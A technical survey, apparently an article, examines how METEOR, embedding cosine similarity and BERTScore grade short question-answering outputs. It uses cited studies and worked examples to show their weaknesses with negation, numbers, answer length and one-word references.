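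METEOR therefore penalizes wordy answers less than ROUGE-L F1 does when the references are short, but it penalizes brief answers much more when the references are full sentences. It also penalizes guessing fairly lightly. The answer "1811, 1812, 1813 or 1814" scores 0.36 against "1813", which is higher than the score for the correct sentence.

### Word order and the choice of alignment

The penalty is METEOR's only check on word order, and its size depends on the alignment rule. The 2005 rule minimises crossings, and Lavie and Denkowski still described it that way in 2009. Meteor 1.5 minimises the number of chunks instead. The table shows the scores for the earlier pair of sentences against "the dog bit the man" under each rule, using the 2005 formula for both.

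| Candidate | Correct? | Fewest crossings | Fewest chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| the man bit the dog | no | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| the man was bitten by the dog | yes | 0.38 | 0.72 |

The difference comes from the word "the". The alignment with the fewest crossings pairs the first "the" in the false sentence with the first "the" in the reference, which leaves four chunks: "the", "man", "bit the" and "dog". The alignment with the fewest chunks keeps "the man" and "the dog" together, which leaves three. The same change reduces the true sentence from four chunks to two.

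The false sentence scores higher under either rule. All five of its words match, so its Fmean is 1, and the penalty is too small to offset that. These figures assume that "bitten" doesn't match "bit". A version that matches the two through their base form, "bite", would raise the true sentence's score to 0.48 or 0.86, still below the false one's.

NLTK uses neither rule. Krishna's documentation describes an alignment with the fewest crossings, but the code works backwards from the end of the candidate and pairs each word with the last available match in the reference. Suppose the reference is "the Danube" and the candidate is "the Danube flows through the city". The code pairs the candidate's second "the" with the "the" in the reference, which splits the match into two chunks and gives a score of 0.42. The alignment with the fewest crossings uses the first "the" and scores 0.78.

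### Synonyms

Matching more kinds of words improved METEOR on translations. On the Arabic data, Banerjee and Lavie's correlation was 0.312 with exact matching, 0.329 after they added the Porter stemmer and 0.347 after they also added synonyms. The Chinese figures were 0.293, 0.318 and 0.331. The gains were modest, but a synonym can matter far more in a one-word answer. If the reference answer is "fall", "autumn" scores 0 on ROUGE but counts as a full match in METEOR.

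However, WordNet matching ignores context and counts two words as synonyms if any sense of one shares a synset with any sense of the other. Banerjee and Lavie themselves call this a "poor-man's synonymy detection algorithm". WordNet lists "gold" and "amber" together as names for a deep yellow colour, so if the question is what a ring is made of and the reference is "gold", the answer "amber" gets the same score as "gold".

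NLTK's version also misses many synonyms. It stems words before looking them up in WordNet, which turns "automobile" into "automobil". WordNet has no such word, so "automobile" scores 0 against "car". The code also converts the answers to lower case but keeps the capitals in WordNet's entries, so "UK" doesn't match "Britain". And it skips every synonym of more than one word. These gaps are serious because names and short phrases are very common answers to factual questions.

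Some versions of METEOR match synonyms only if the user asks for it. Version 0.6 uses exact and stem matching by default, and its WordNet options require extra software and work only for English (Agarwal, Banerjee and Lavie, 2007, *The METEOR MT Evaluation System, Version 0.6*). Lavie and Agarwal had found no freely available WordNet for French, German or Spanish. Denkowski's manual for Meteor 1.5 lists 17 supported languages, and English is still the only one with synonym matching.

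Meteor 1.5 partly fills this gap with paraphrase tables, which can match whole phrases. The program that builds them looks for phrases that share a translation. If f stands for a foreign phrase, the probability that e₂ is a paraphrase of e₁ is:

P(e₂ | e₁) = Σ P(f | e₁) × P(e₂ | f)

The sum runs over every f that translates both. Denkowski and Lavie discard paraphrases with a probability below 0.01. The manual lists ready-made tables for English and five other languages, and users can build more from translated texts. A table can only contain phrases that occur in the texts it was built from, so it is likely to cover everyday wording better than rare names or technical terms.

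Inexact matches also count for less in this version. The English weights are 0.8 for a synonym and 0.6 for a shared stem or a paraphrase. Without an exemption from the penalty, "autumn" against "fall" scores 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32.

### An early test on dialogue

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested METEOR on replies in conversations. The Twitter part of the study used 20 conversations with five possible replies each. Volunteers rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these ratings with automatic scores based on one reference reply.

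They then split the 100 replies at a six-word difference in length between reply and reference. The 47 replies closer in length had a mean METEOR score of 0.239, and the other 53 had 0.207 (p < 0.01). The mean human ratings, 2.66 and 2.57, did not differ significantly (p = 0.73). METEOR's 13% drop was much smaller than the 41% drop for BLEU-1, a version of BLEU that counts single words.

This is reasonable evidence that METEOR is sensitive to length differences that matter little to people. But Liu and colleagues grouped replies that were too long with those that were too short, so it doesn't test the asymmetry between long and short answers. Conversation is also a harder case than factual question answering, since two good replies may have nothing in common. METEOR's Spearman correlation with the human ratings was only 0.19 on Twitter and 0.06 on technical-support conversations about the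 Ubuntu operating system, while the ratings from two halves of the human group correlated with each other at about 0.95 on both.

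## Cosine similarity and BERTScore: closeness in topic and correctness

Embedding metrics can give credit to a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, such as "elevation" against "relief", which ROUGE scores at 0. But a wrong answer such as "Milan" may also score well against "Rome", because both are Italian cities. A score of 0.8 can indicate a close match under one network and no match under another.

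### From text to vector

An encoder is a network that turns a text into an embedding. Most current encoders are transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and they work in four steps:

1. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which here can be words or parts of words.
2. The network computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The neighbouring tokens affect the result, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan".
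3. Pooling merges the token vectors into one. Mean pooling averages them, while some encoders use the vector of a special marker added to the text.
4. Normalisation divides the vector by its length, so that every text has a vector of length 1. The cosine of two such vectors is just the sum of the products of their entries.

BERT, an early transformer, learned by predicting hidden words. That task doesn't train the average of its token vectors to be a good summary of a sentence, so sentence encoders get further training for this purpose. According to Oliva and colleagues, Sentence-BERT fine-tunes BERT so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Many later encoders use contrastive training, which moves the vectors of matching texts together and those of other texts apart. How similar the vectors of contradictory sentences are then depends heavily on which pairs the developers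 counted as matching.

BERTScore skips the pooling step and compares token vectors directly. For each token in one text, it finds the highest cosine with any token in the other:

recall = average over reference tokens of the highest cosine with a candidate token

precision = average over candidate tokens of the highest cosine with a reference token

F1 is again their harmonic mean. Users can also give rare words more weight.

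BERTScore is similar to ROUGE-1 with partial credit, and it shares ROUGE-1's problem with one-word references. Suppose the reference is "Rome" and the candidate is "The capital of Italy is Rome." Suppose also that the two vectors for "Rome" have a cosine of 0.9, because their contexts differ, and that the other five words average 0.4 against "Rome". Recall is 0.9, precision is 0.48 and F1 is 0.63. If the wrong answer "Milan" has a cosine of 0.8 with "Rome", its F1 is 0.8, which is higher than the correct answer's. These cosines are invented, but the five extra words will lower precision under any encoder that places them far from "Rome".

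### Contradictions

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared a headline about polar bears with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Human raters had given the paraphrase 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine encoders gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally.

Other sources report similar figures for shorter texts. The documentation for LlamaIndex, a framework for building applications on language models, includes an example in which a wrong colour passes as a correct answer. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) tested three encoders on medical phrases.

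| Texts compared | Same meaning? | Cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| polar bear headline / paraphrase | yes | 0.82 to 0.95 | Cao |
| polar bear headline / negation | no | 0.93 to 0.97 | Cao |
| "The sky is blue." / "The sky is yellow." | no | 0.92 | LlamaIndex |
| "CHF" / "Congestive heart failure" | yes | 0.20, 0.27, 0.74 | *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* |
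| "Evidence of tumour" / "No evidence of tumour" | no | 0.80, 0.87, 0.96 | *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* |

All three medical encoders scored the contradiction above the correct expansion of the abbreviation. The encoder that scored the expansion highest (0.74) also scored the contradiction highest (0.96), so none of the three solves both problems.

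In longer texts, a negation can have almost no effect on cosine similarity. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) took a long sentence about research grants and changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", which gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating the sentence instead gave 0.98.

Cao also ran a larger test on a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. For pairs that people rated 0.6 to 0.8, the encoders placed a sentence closer to its negation than to its partner in 52% of cases. For pairs rated above 0.8, the partner was closer in 77% of cases. Cao partly blames the rating scale, which is mainly about topic. Texts that share a topic but aren't equivalent get 0.2, and those that differ in some important information get 0.6, so a score of 0.7 for a negation isn't absurd. Placing a sentence near its negation is also useful in a search engine,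 where someone looking for evidence on a claim wants texts for and against it, but grading requires telling the two apart.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, disputes the common view that encoders can't represent negation. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but restate it by changing most of the words. In Frias's examples, texts with reversed meanings shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, while faithful restatements shared about 6%, so a test on such pairs mostly measures wording.

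Frias built 80 pairs in which agreement and shared wording varied independently, and measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a random agreeing pair scores above a random contradictory one. Guessing would give 0.5. When Frias compared closely worded reversals with loosely worded restatements, every reversal outscored every restatement in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder setting and task, giving an AUROC of 0. When the wording was equally close, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90.

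So reversing a text's meaning does change the similarity score from a good encoder, but differences in wording can easily change it more. The test is small, with ten pairs of each kind per task, and its texts are statements and instructions rather than answers to questions. Still, this problem is common in question answering, because a wrong answer often repeats everything in the reference except the crucial word. Frias also ran LlamaIndex's answer grader at its default threshold of 0.8. Depending on the encoder, it accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers, and its acceptance rate for right answers was only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points higher.

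BERTScore has the same weakness. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) reports an average BERTScore of 0.85 for translations with one critical error, such as a word replaced by its opposite. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews earlier tests in which scores dropped when sentences were damaged in other ways but stayed relatively high when they were negated.

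### Numbers

*BERTScore* (2019), which introduced the metric, noted that it had difficulty detecting factual errors and gave "1.80 metres" a low score against the equivalent "5ft 11in". *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) searched for changes that BERTScore misses and found many involving numbers, dates and pronouns. In some of its examples, the damaged text scored slightly higher than the original.

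In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested BERTScore on financial sentences that differed only in a number. "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" scored 0.97 against the same sentence with 20%. In another case, 4% scored higher against 40% (0.976) than against 3.56% (0.964). They explain that the tokeniser breaks "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", so no single token represents the value, and that the matching step pairs "4" with "40" because the tokens look alike.

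BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to numerical closeness, though. When Huang and colleagues made random changes to a number in one sentence, the closest value scored above the most distant one in 92% of cases. When they compared pairs from different sentences, the pair with the smaller numerical change scored higher in 67% of cases for random changes and 48% for rule-based ones, such as shifted dates or decimal places. An encoder with extra training on financial text did no better. The second test is closer to grading, because a grading threshold applies to answers to many different questions. For many questions, numerical closeness is also irrelevant, since 1812 is just as wrong as 1912 if the answer is 1813.

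Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested cosine similarity between questions and answers, without reference answers. For each of 1,000 questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company, they wrote two answers that differed only in the number ("a 20% stake" and "a 5% stake"). On average, thirteen encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time. For four-digit whole numbers, they did so 50% of the time, the same as guessing. This task is harder than comparing an answer with a reference, because the encoder has to capture which numbers are "over 15%". But the results suggest that replacing the reference with the question would not help much with numerical answers.

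### One word without its question

None of these tests compares a bare "yes" with a bare "no". The colour example from LlamaIndex is the closest, but its two sentences share a subject.

An encoder that receives only the word "yes" produces the same vector whatever the question was, so each encoder gives a fixed cosine similarity between "yes" and "no". If that value is above the pass threshold, every answer of "yes" where "no" is correct will pass, and so will the reverse. If it is below, these wrong answers fail, but correct replies like "It did" may fail too. For yes-or-no questions, a program that just looks for the word is more reliable and needs less computation.

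Similarly, an answer of "1812" graded against a reference answer of "1813" may be acceptable for a question about roughly when a book appeared and wrong for one about the exact year, but the cosine similarity is the same for both questions.

A single word also has no surrounding context to show which meaning is intended. If the reference is "mercury", "quicksilver" is correct for a question about thermometers but wrong for one about planets. An encoder given only the two words has to place "mercury" somewhere between the metal, the planet and the Roman god.

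Word frequency can also affect the score. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) compared uses of the same word with the same meaning and found that their cosine fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled. At that rate, a word a thousand times more common than another would score about 0.1 lower, so a fixed threshold is somewhat stricter for common words than for rare ones.

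### Scores with no fixed zero

Many encoders place all texts in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts point in similar directions and have a cosine well above 0. Researchers call this anisotropy. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured it on Reddit comments and on answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They tested three encoders: BGE and mpnet, which are trained for sentence similarity, and DeBERTa, a relative of BERT that is not.

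The last column of the table rescales a cosine of 0.8 so that an average random pair of Reddit comments gets 0 and identical texts get 1. The formula is (0.8 − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average cosine for random pairs.

| Encoder | Random Reddit pair | Random Stack Exchange pair | 0.8 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.92 | 0.93 | −1.63 |
| BGE | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| mpnet | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

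A cosine of 0.8 can be interpreted only if the reader knows the encoder and its baseline, which also depends somewhat on the texts. With DeBERTa, a score of 0.8 means that two texts are less alike than two random comments, while with mpnet it is strong evidence that they share a topic.

*Benchmarking LLM powered Chatbots* (2023) found a similar gap when comparing reference answers with random words. The average similarity was about 0.5 under one encoder and 0 under another.

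An encoder with a high baseline can still rank texts well, even if all its scores fall between 0.7 and 1. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, found average cosines between sentences of about 0.8 for e5-large, 0.4 for bge-large and 0.2 for all-mpnet, although the three perform about equally well in practice.

Developers can estimate a baseline for their own data by scoring each candidate against the reference for a different question. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but leaves their order unchanged, so a contradiction that outscored a paraphrase will still outscore it.

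### Training choices and the Netflix argument

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raised a more fundamental objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied the linear models behind recommender systems, which learn one vector for each user and one for each item. The model predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

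Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (1, 2). The user's dot products with the items are 3 and −1, and the cosine between the items is 0. If we multiply the first entry of every item by 3 and divide the first entry of every user by 3, the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (1/3, 2). The dot products do not change, so the model makes the same predictions, but the cosine between the items is now 0.8.

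Steck and colleagues proved that one common way of training these models does not determine this scaling, so the resulting cosines are arbitrary. In an extreme case, every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. Another common method gives unique cosines, but they say it's an open question whether these are the best measure of similarity. The two methods differ in their regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model's numbers from growing too large.

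Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replied that the ambiguity disappears when embeddings are constrained to length 1 and the training objective suits this constraint. This is a good answer for encoders trained on cosine similarity, and Steck and colleagues themselves suggest such training as a remedy. Normalising embeddings after training isn't enough, because cosine similarity already ignores length.

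The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but haven't proved it, so their argument doesn't show that the cosines of sentence encoders are arbitrary. But those cosines still depend on training decisions that have nothing to do with whether an answer is correct, so a cosine can be a bad grade even when it is well defined.

### Length

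Liu and Shu took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. Between 10 and 150 words, the average cosine similarity between different comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 under DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 under BGE. Under mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. Because BGE is trained on sentences, its result shows that sentence training alone doesn't stop similarity from rising with length.

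Liu and Shu ran the test because an earlier study by Liu, using DeBERTa, had seemed to show that conservative users' comments became more alike after late 2022, while liberal users' comments changed much less. The conservative comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. To see how much length alone could explain, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from any group and month. This length-only placebo reproduced 81% of the difference between the groups. A comparison between two versions of a chatbot could mislead in the same way if one of them writes longer answers.

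However, the truncation test compares texts of equal length, so by itself it doesn't show what happens when the reference has one word and the answer has twelve.

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, give a formula for unequal lengths. They treat each token vector as a component shared by all tokens plus random noise. Mean pooling keeps the shared component but averages out the noise, so longer texts end up closer to the shared direction. For unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is approximately:

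1 / (√(1 + ρ/m) × √(1 + ρ/n))

Here ρ is the squared size of the noise divided by the squared size of the shared component. If there is no shared component, unrelated texts score about 0 at any length and the effect disappears.

The same model can be extended to a correct answer by letting one of the candidate's n tokens be identical to a one-token reference. The expected cosine is then √((1 + ρ/n) / (1 + ρ)). With ρ = 1, the results are:

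| Words in the candidate | Contains the reference word | Unrelated to it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

As candidates get longer, correct ones score lower and unrelated ones score higher, until a threshold can hardly separate them. Real encoders are more complicated, since the words in a sentence are related and a word's vector changes with its context. But the table shows why even a metric that doesn't count words can be unreliable when the reference is short and the answer is long.

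The direct evidence on how unequal length affects cosine similarity comes from tasks other than grading. Mitra and Kumar compared English sentences with translations that had the same meaning, using vectors from the middle of a general language model, Mistral 7B. The ratio of the two lengths accounted for 23% of the variation in cosine similarity for French and 33% for German. Such vectors are a less favourable case than those from a sentence encoder. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) tested encoders built for search and found that a sentence containing the evidence for a query scored higher alone than with the rest of its document attached. This resembles a correct answer losing marks for added background.

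Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, was more reassuring about the sentence encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, concluding that length alone was unlikely to shift the cosine much. Foland generated short and long paraphrases of 490 paragraphs and found that no single entry of the embedding had a correlation above 0.45 with text length. This is useful evidence for paragraphs but weaker evidence for short answers, because the originals were typically 40 to 100 words long. Many weak correlations could also add up. The cosine between a paragraph and its paraphrase did fall when their lengths differed greatly, though small changes in meaning may explain this.

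In the same paper, the cosine between a text and its summary fell to about 0.86 times its previous value each time the summary's length halved. Summaries lose content as well as words, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. But a one-word answer may omit nothing that matters, and the encoder can't take that into account.

Gao and colleagues argue that the main cause is semantic shift, the change of meaning from one sentence to the next within a text, rather than length. They lengthened texts by repeating each sentence, by adding the sentences that followed it, or by adding random sentences. On scientific abstracts, ten repetitions reduced the average distance between texts a little, and ten random sentences reduced it about three times as much.

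Their theory also covers a short reference that matches one sentence of a longer answer. If the answer's vector is the average of k sentence vectors of length 1, and the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the sentences is C, then the average cosine between the whole answer and one of its sentences is:

√(1 − C × (k − 1)/k)

With two sentences and C = 0.6, this is 0.84, and with ten it is 0.68. If the ten sentences stay close to one topic (C = 0.2), it is 0.91. So an answer that elaborates on one point should lose much less similarity than an answer of the same length that adds other facts. Real encoders don't average separate sentences exactly, but the predicted relationship held well in a test with bge-large (Spearman's ρ of 0.88).

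This fits the other results fairly well. A 150-word comment usually covers more than its first ten words do, so Liu and Shu's truncation test can't separate the effect of length from that of varied content. The distinction matters less in grading than in theory, because longer answers usually contain more.

BERTScore has no pooling step, but extra words still affect its scores. They tend to lower precision, as in the example with "Rome", but can raise recall by giving each reference token more possible matches. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (2026) reports a related bias in search. A model that matched texts token by token wrongly retrieved passages much longer than the relevant ones, while a model with one vector per text did this much less. Using only BERTScore's recall could therefore reward padding.

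### Remedies

A sentence encoder is a better choice than averaged vectors from a network like DeBERTa, but it can still have a high baseline and a clear length effect, as BGE does. The length effect can also run in the opposite direction. Liu and Shu found that mpnet's average cosine on Stack Exchange answers fell with length up to about 40 words. Developers therefore need to test the encoder on texts like their own.

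Comparing only texts of similar length removes much of the bias from averages. When Liu and Shu divided the Reddit comments into five length groups and averaged the results, the difference between conservatives and liberals was no longer statistically significant under any of the three encoders. Developers can group answers by length in the same way when they compare two systems. Grouping doesn't help with a single twelve-word answer whose only reference is one word, but a baseline from unrelated answers of the same length would show how much of the score comes from length.

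Centring subtracts the average vector of all texts from each embedding, to remove the shared direction. The usual next step is to scale the results to length 1, and this can reverse a real difference in similarity. Suppose the average is (10, 0). The embeddings (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) are almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9998. After centring they become (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), and their cosine is −1. The embeddings (10, 3) and (10, 2) start with a slightly lower cosine, 0.996, and end with a cosine of 1.

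Liu and Shu found such a reversal in data from a well-known experiment, which had found that stories by writers who had seen an AI-generated idea were more alike than stories by writers who hadn't. All three encoders confirmed this with the original embeddings but showed the opposite after centring and rescaling. Centring also didn't remove the length effect under DeBERTa, where the average cosine was 0.34 at 10 words, 0.03 at 40 and 0.32 at 150.

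Other remedies target negation. Cao gives more weight to the entries of an embedding that best separate paraphrases from negations, which improves results without retraining the encoder. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) retrains encoders on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. Both are promising, but Frias's results are a reason to test any such repair on texts from a different source. Frias's combination of cosine similarity and a measure of shared wording classified 75% of cases correctly on the first set of texts (averaged over the two classes) but only 53% on a set written separately. A model trained to detect contradictions also fell to near chance on the second set.

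Embedding the question with each one-word answer gives the encoder context, such as that "mercury" is a metal or that "no" refers to a particular claim. But it also adds the same words to both texts, which raises the cosine whether the answer is right or wrong. In Mitra and Kumar's model with ρ = 1, two unrelated one-word answers have an expected cosine of 0.50, and adding the same nine-word question to both raises it to 0.99. Real encoders may do better, because the question also changes the vector of the answer word. However, "The sky is yellow." already scores 0.92 against "The sky is blue." with only three shared words, so developers who try this should expect to need a much higher threshold and should check that wrong answers fall below it.

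## Answers of a few words: equivalence and what the tests found

Whether two short answers are equivalent often depends on the question. "UV" and "ultraviolet" are interchangeable if the question asks what kind of radiation the ozone layer absorbs, but only "ultraviolet" is correct if it asks what "UV" stands for. "Priestley" is as good as "Joseph Priestley" if the question asks who discovered oxygen, but not if it asks for the discoverer's first name. ROUGE, METEOR and cosine similarity normally compare the answers without using the question.

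### A definition of equivalence

Bulian and colleagues define equivalence formally in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. A candidate can replace the reference if it meets two conditions, given the question and the source passage:

1. It contains at least all the relevant information in the reference.
2. It adds nothing misleading, and not too much that is superfluous.

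This relation runs in only one direction. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about how many plant species the Amazon region has, with the answers "40,000" and "tens of thousands". "40,000" can replace a reference answer of "tens of thousands", because it is more precise and the passage supports it. But if the reference is "40,000", "tens of thousands" fails because it leaves out relevant information. Risch and colleagues instead rated similarity, which is the same in both directions, and the human rating for this pair was 0.5 out of 1.

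Two answers can be equivalent without being similar, and similar without being equivalent. These examples from Bulian and colleagues all come from SQuAD:

| Question (shortened) | Reference | Candidate | F1 | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much will sea levels rise by 2100? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | yes |
| Who did Tesla think would run the world? | women | Queen Bees | 0 | yes |
| What types of teachers are retiring the most? | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | yes |
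| What is typical of the weather, besides sunny days? | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | no |
| How are NP and co-NP believed to be related? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.84 | no |

"Secondary school" is acceptable only because the question already mentions teachers. "Queen Bees" is acceptable only because Tesla used the phrase as a metaphor for women, which a grader can learn from the passage but not from the question. The last candidate, a different claim about classes of computational problems, has the highest F1 of the five.

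Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human ratings of answers that several systems gave to SQuAD questions. They excluded every answer that exactly matched a reference. Raters judged the answer equivalent to the reference in 55% of the remaining pairs, so exact match was wrong about more than half of the answers it rejected in this sample.

They then used the ratings to test other metrics. With a threshold of 0.5, F1 agreed with the raters on 76% of test pairs and BERTScore on 70%. Choosing the best threshold on the training data raised F1 to 83% but BERTScore only to 71%. A classifier called BEM, which they trained on their own ratings, reached 90%, but it had an advantage because its training and test answers came from the same dataset.

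BEM's results also suggest that the direction of the comparison matters more than the question. A version that treats the two answers symmetrically agreed with the raters on only 85% of pairs. Adding the question raised accuracy on one system's answers from 89.3% to 90.7%, so most SQuAD pairs can apparently be judged without it.

### Pairs with and without a shared word

Risch and colleagues ran one of the first tests of embedding metrics on very short answers. They took 942 pairs of SQuAD reference answers, each pair written by two people for the same question, and sorted them into three classes: same meaning ("UV" and "ultraviolet"), approximately similar ("Priestley" and "Joseph Priestley"), and dissimilar ("power steering" and "air conditioning"). Two of the researchers labelled each pair, and a third settled disagreements.

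They reported results separately for the 566 pairs that shared no words and the 376 that shared at least one. They did the same for 3,658 pairs from NQ-open, each pairing a reference answer with a model's answer. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human labels.

| | SQuAD, no shared word | SQuAD, shared word | NQ-open, no shared word | NQ-open, shared word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
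| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| METEOR | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Second human annotator | 0.61 | 0.68 | – | – |

The split matters because F1 is 0 for every pair without a shared word, so "UV" and "ultraviolet" get the same score as "power steering" and "air conditioning". ROUGE-L should also be 0 for these pairs, and its small positive correlation probably comes from differences in how the programs split text into words or stem them.

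A single correlation for all 942 pairs would hide this weakness. Pairs that share a word are more likely to be similar, so an overlap metric could get a respectable correlation just by separating them from pairs that share none. The result would then depend on the proportion of each kind in the dataset. In the NQ-open data, 85% of the pairs had no word in common.

The SQuAD figures make cosine similarity look better than it would in most grading. People wrote both answers in each pair as correct answers, so the test measures how well a metric detects similarity between them, not whether it can reject "Milan" when the reference is "Rome". The NQ-open labels show whether a model's answer is correct, and cosine similarity correlated much less strongly with them. For pairs with a shared word, its correlation was slightly lower than ROUGE-L's. Encoders have improved since 2021, so these gaps may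 have changed.

### A test on nine datasets

In *SMILE*, Kendre, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the metrics on 225 model answers, 25 from each of nine datasets. Three datasets had questions about text, three about images and three about videos. Most reference answers were a word or a short phrase, but the models often replied in sentences.

They also tested contained matching, which counts an answer as correct if the reference string occurs anywhere in it. They then repeated the whole test with each reference rewritten as a sentence. One of the image datasets, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a bowl. The table gives correlations with the human grades.

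| Metric | All datasets, original references | Yes/no, original references | All datasets, rewritten references | Yes/no, rewritten references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| METEOR | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.49 | −0.16 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| BERTScore | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Contained matching | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

With the original references, contained matching, the simplest of the five, had the highest correlation. ROUGE-L, METEOR and cosine similarity were close to useless on yes-or-no questions.

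These figures are quite uncertain. A correlation of 0 on 25 answers has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.4, so the yes-or-no results don't rule out a modest positive correlation for any of the metrics. The averages over nine datasets are more precise, perhaps to within 0.1, but the difference between contained matching and METEOR could still be due to chance.

The averages are also flawed, because they match the figures for the individual datasets only if the minus signs are dropped. Dropping them raises a metric's average when it ranks answers the wrong way round. Restoring the signs lowers the average for cosine similarity from 0.49 to 0.45 on the original references. On the rewritten references, it lowers the average for ROUGE-L from 0.28 to 0.20 and for METEOR from 0.31 to 0.23.

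Kendre and colleagues graded the answers themselves while proposing a rival metric, SMILE, which combines cosine similarity with contained matching and scored 0.79. Their grading rules probably also favoured contained matching. An answer counted as correct if the grader could verify it from the reference, and extra information didn't count against it. If the reference was "man", they marked the answer "person" as unclear and later treated it as wrong. These are reasons to be cautious about the ranking, though the low scores for ROUGE-L and cosine similarity remain plausible.

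### Rewriting the reference as a sentence

When references are shorter than answers, one remedy is to lengthen the references. Kendre and colleagues had a small language model turn each question and its reference into a sentence. For the question "What is the Conversion Rate for Event?", with the reference "8", it produced "The conversion rate of an event is 8".

This made the metrics worse overall. The example shows why:

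| Candidate | Correct? | ROUGE-L against "8" | ROUGE-L against the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| The rate is 8 | yes | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| The conversion rate of an event is 5 | no | 0 | 0.88 |

Both correct answers score above the wrong one when graded against the original reference, "8". When the reference is the sentence instead, the wrong answer scores highest, because seven of the sentence's eight words are filler that any answer might contain. The original reference is short, but it contains only the information that matters. Filler also raises the cosine similarity of right and wrong answers alike, as in the earlier example of the blue and yellow skies.

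But the effect varied a lot between datasets. On HotpotQA, where most answers are names or other short phrases, rewriting lowered ROUGE-L's correlation from 0.60 to 0.04 and cosine similarity's from 0.66 to 0.20. On the yes-or-no questions it helped considerably. This makes sense because a reply like "There is a bowl on the table" shares nothing with the reference "yes" but has much in common with the rewritten reference, "There is a bowl in the image". But a reply that there is no bowl has almost as much in common with that sentence, and Kendre and colleagues report that the metrics scored such contradictions too highly.

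So rewriting may be worth trying when the reference is just "yes" or "no" and the systems reply in sentences, but it is likely to do harm for names and numbers.

### Shortening the candidate

Keeping the short references and shortening the candidates instead seems more promising. In *Multi-Layered Evaluation Using a Fusion of Metrics and LLMs as Judges*, Rahnamoun and Shamsfard (2025) did this by giving each question and long answer to a small reading-comprehension model, which picked out the words that answered the question. For example, it extracted "Argentina" from "Germany defeated Argentina 1-0 in the 1990 FIFA World Cup Final".

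The test used 1,088 answers to questions from Natural Questions and 1,245 from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Human graders had already marked the full answers right or wrong. The table shows how often each metric, with a threshold of 0.5, agreed with the graders.

| Metric | Natural Questions, full answer | Natural Questions, shortened | TriviaQA, full answer | TriviaQA, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
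| Exact match | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| METEOR | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

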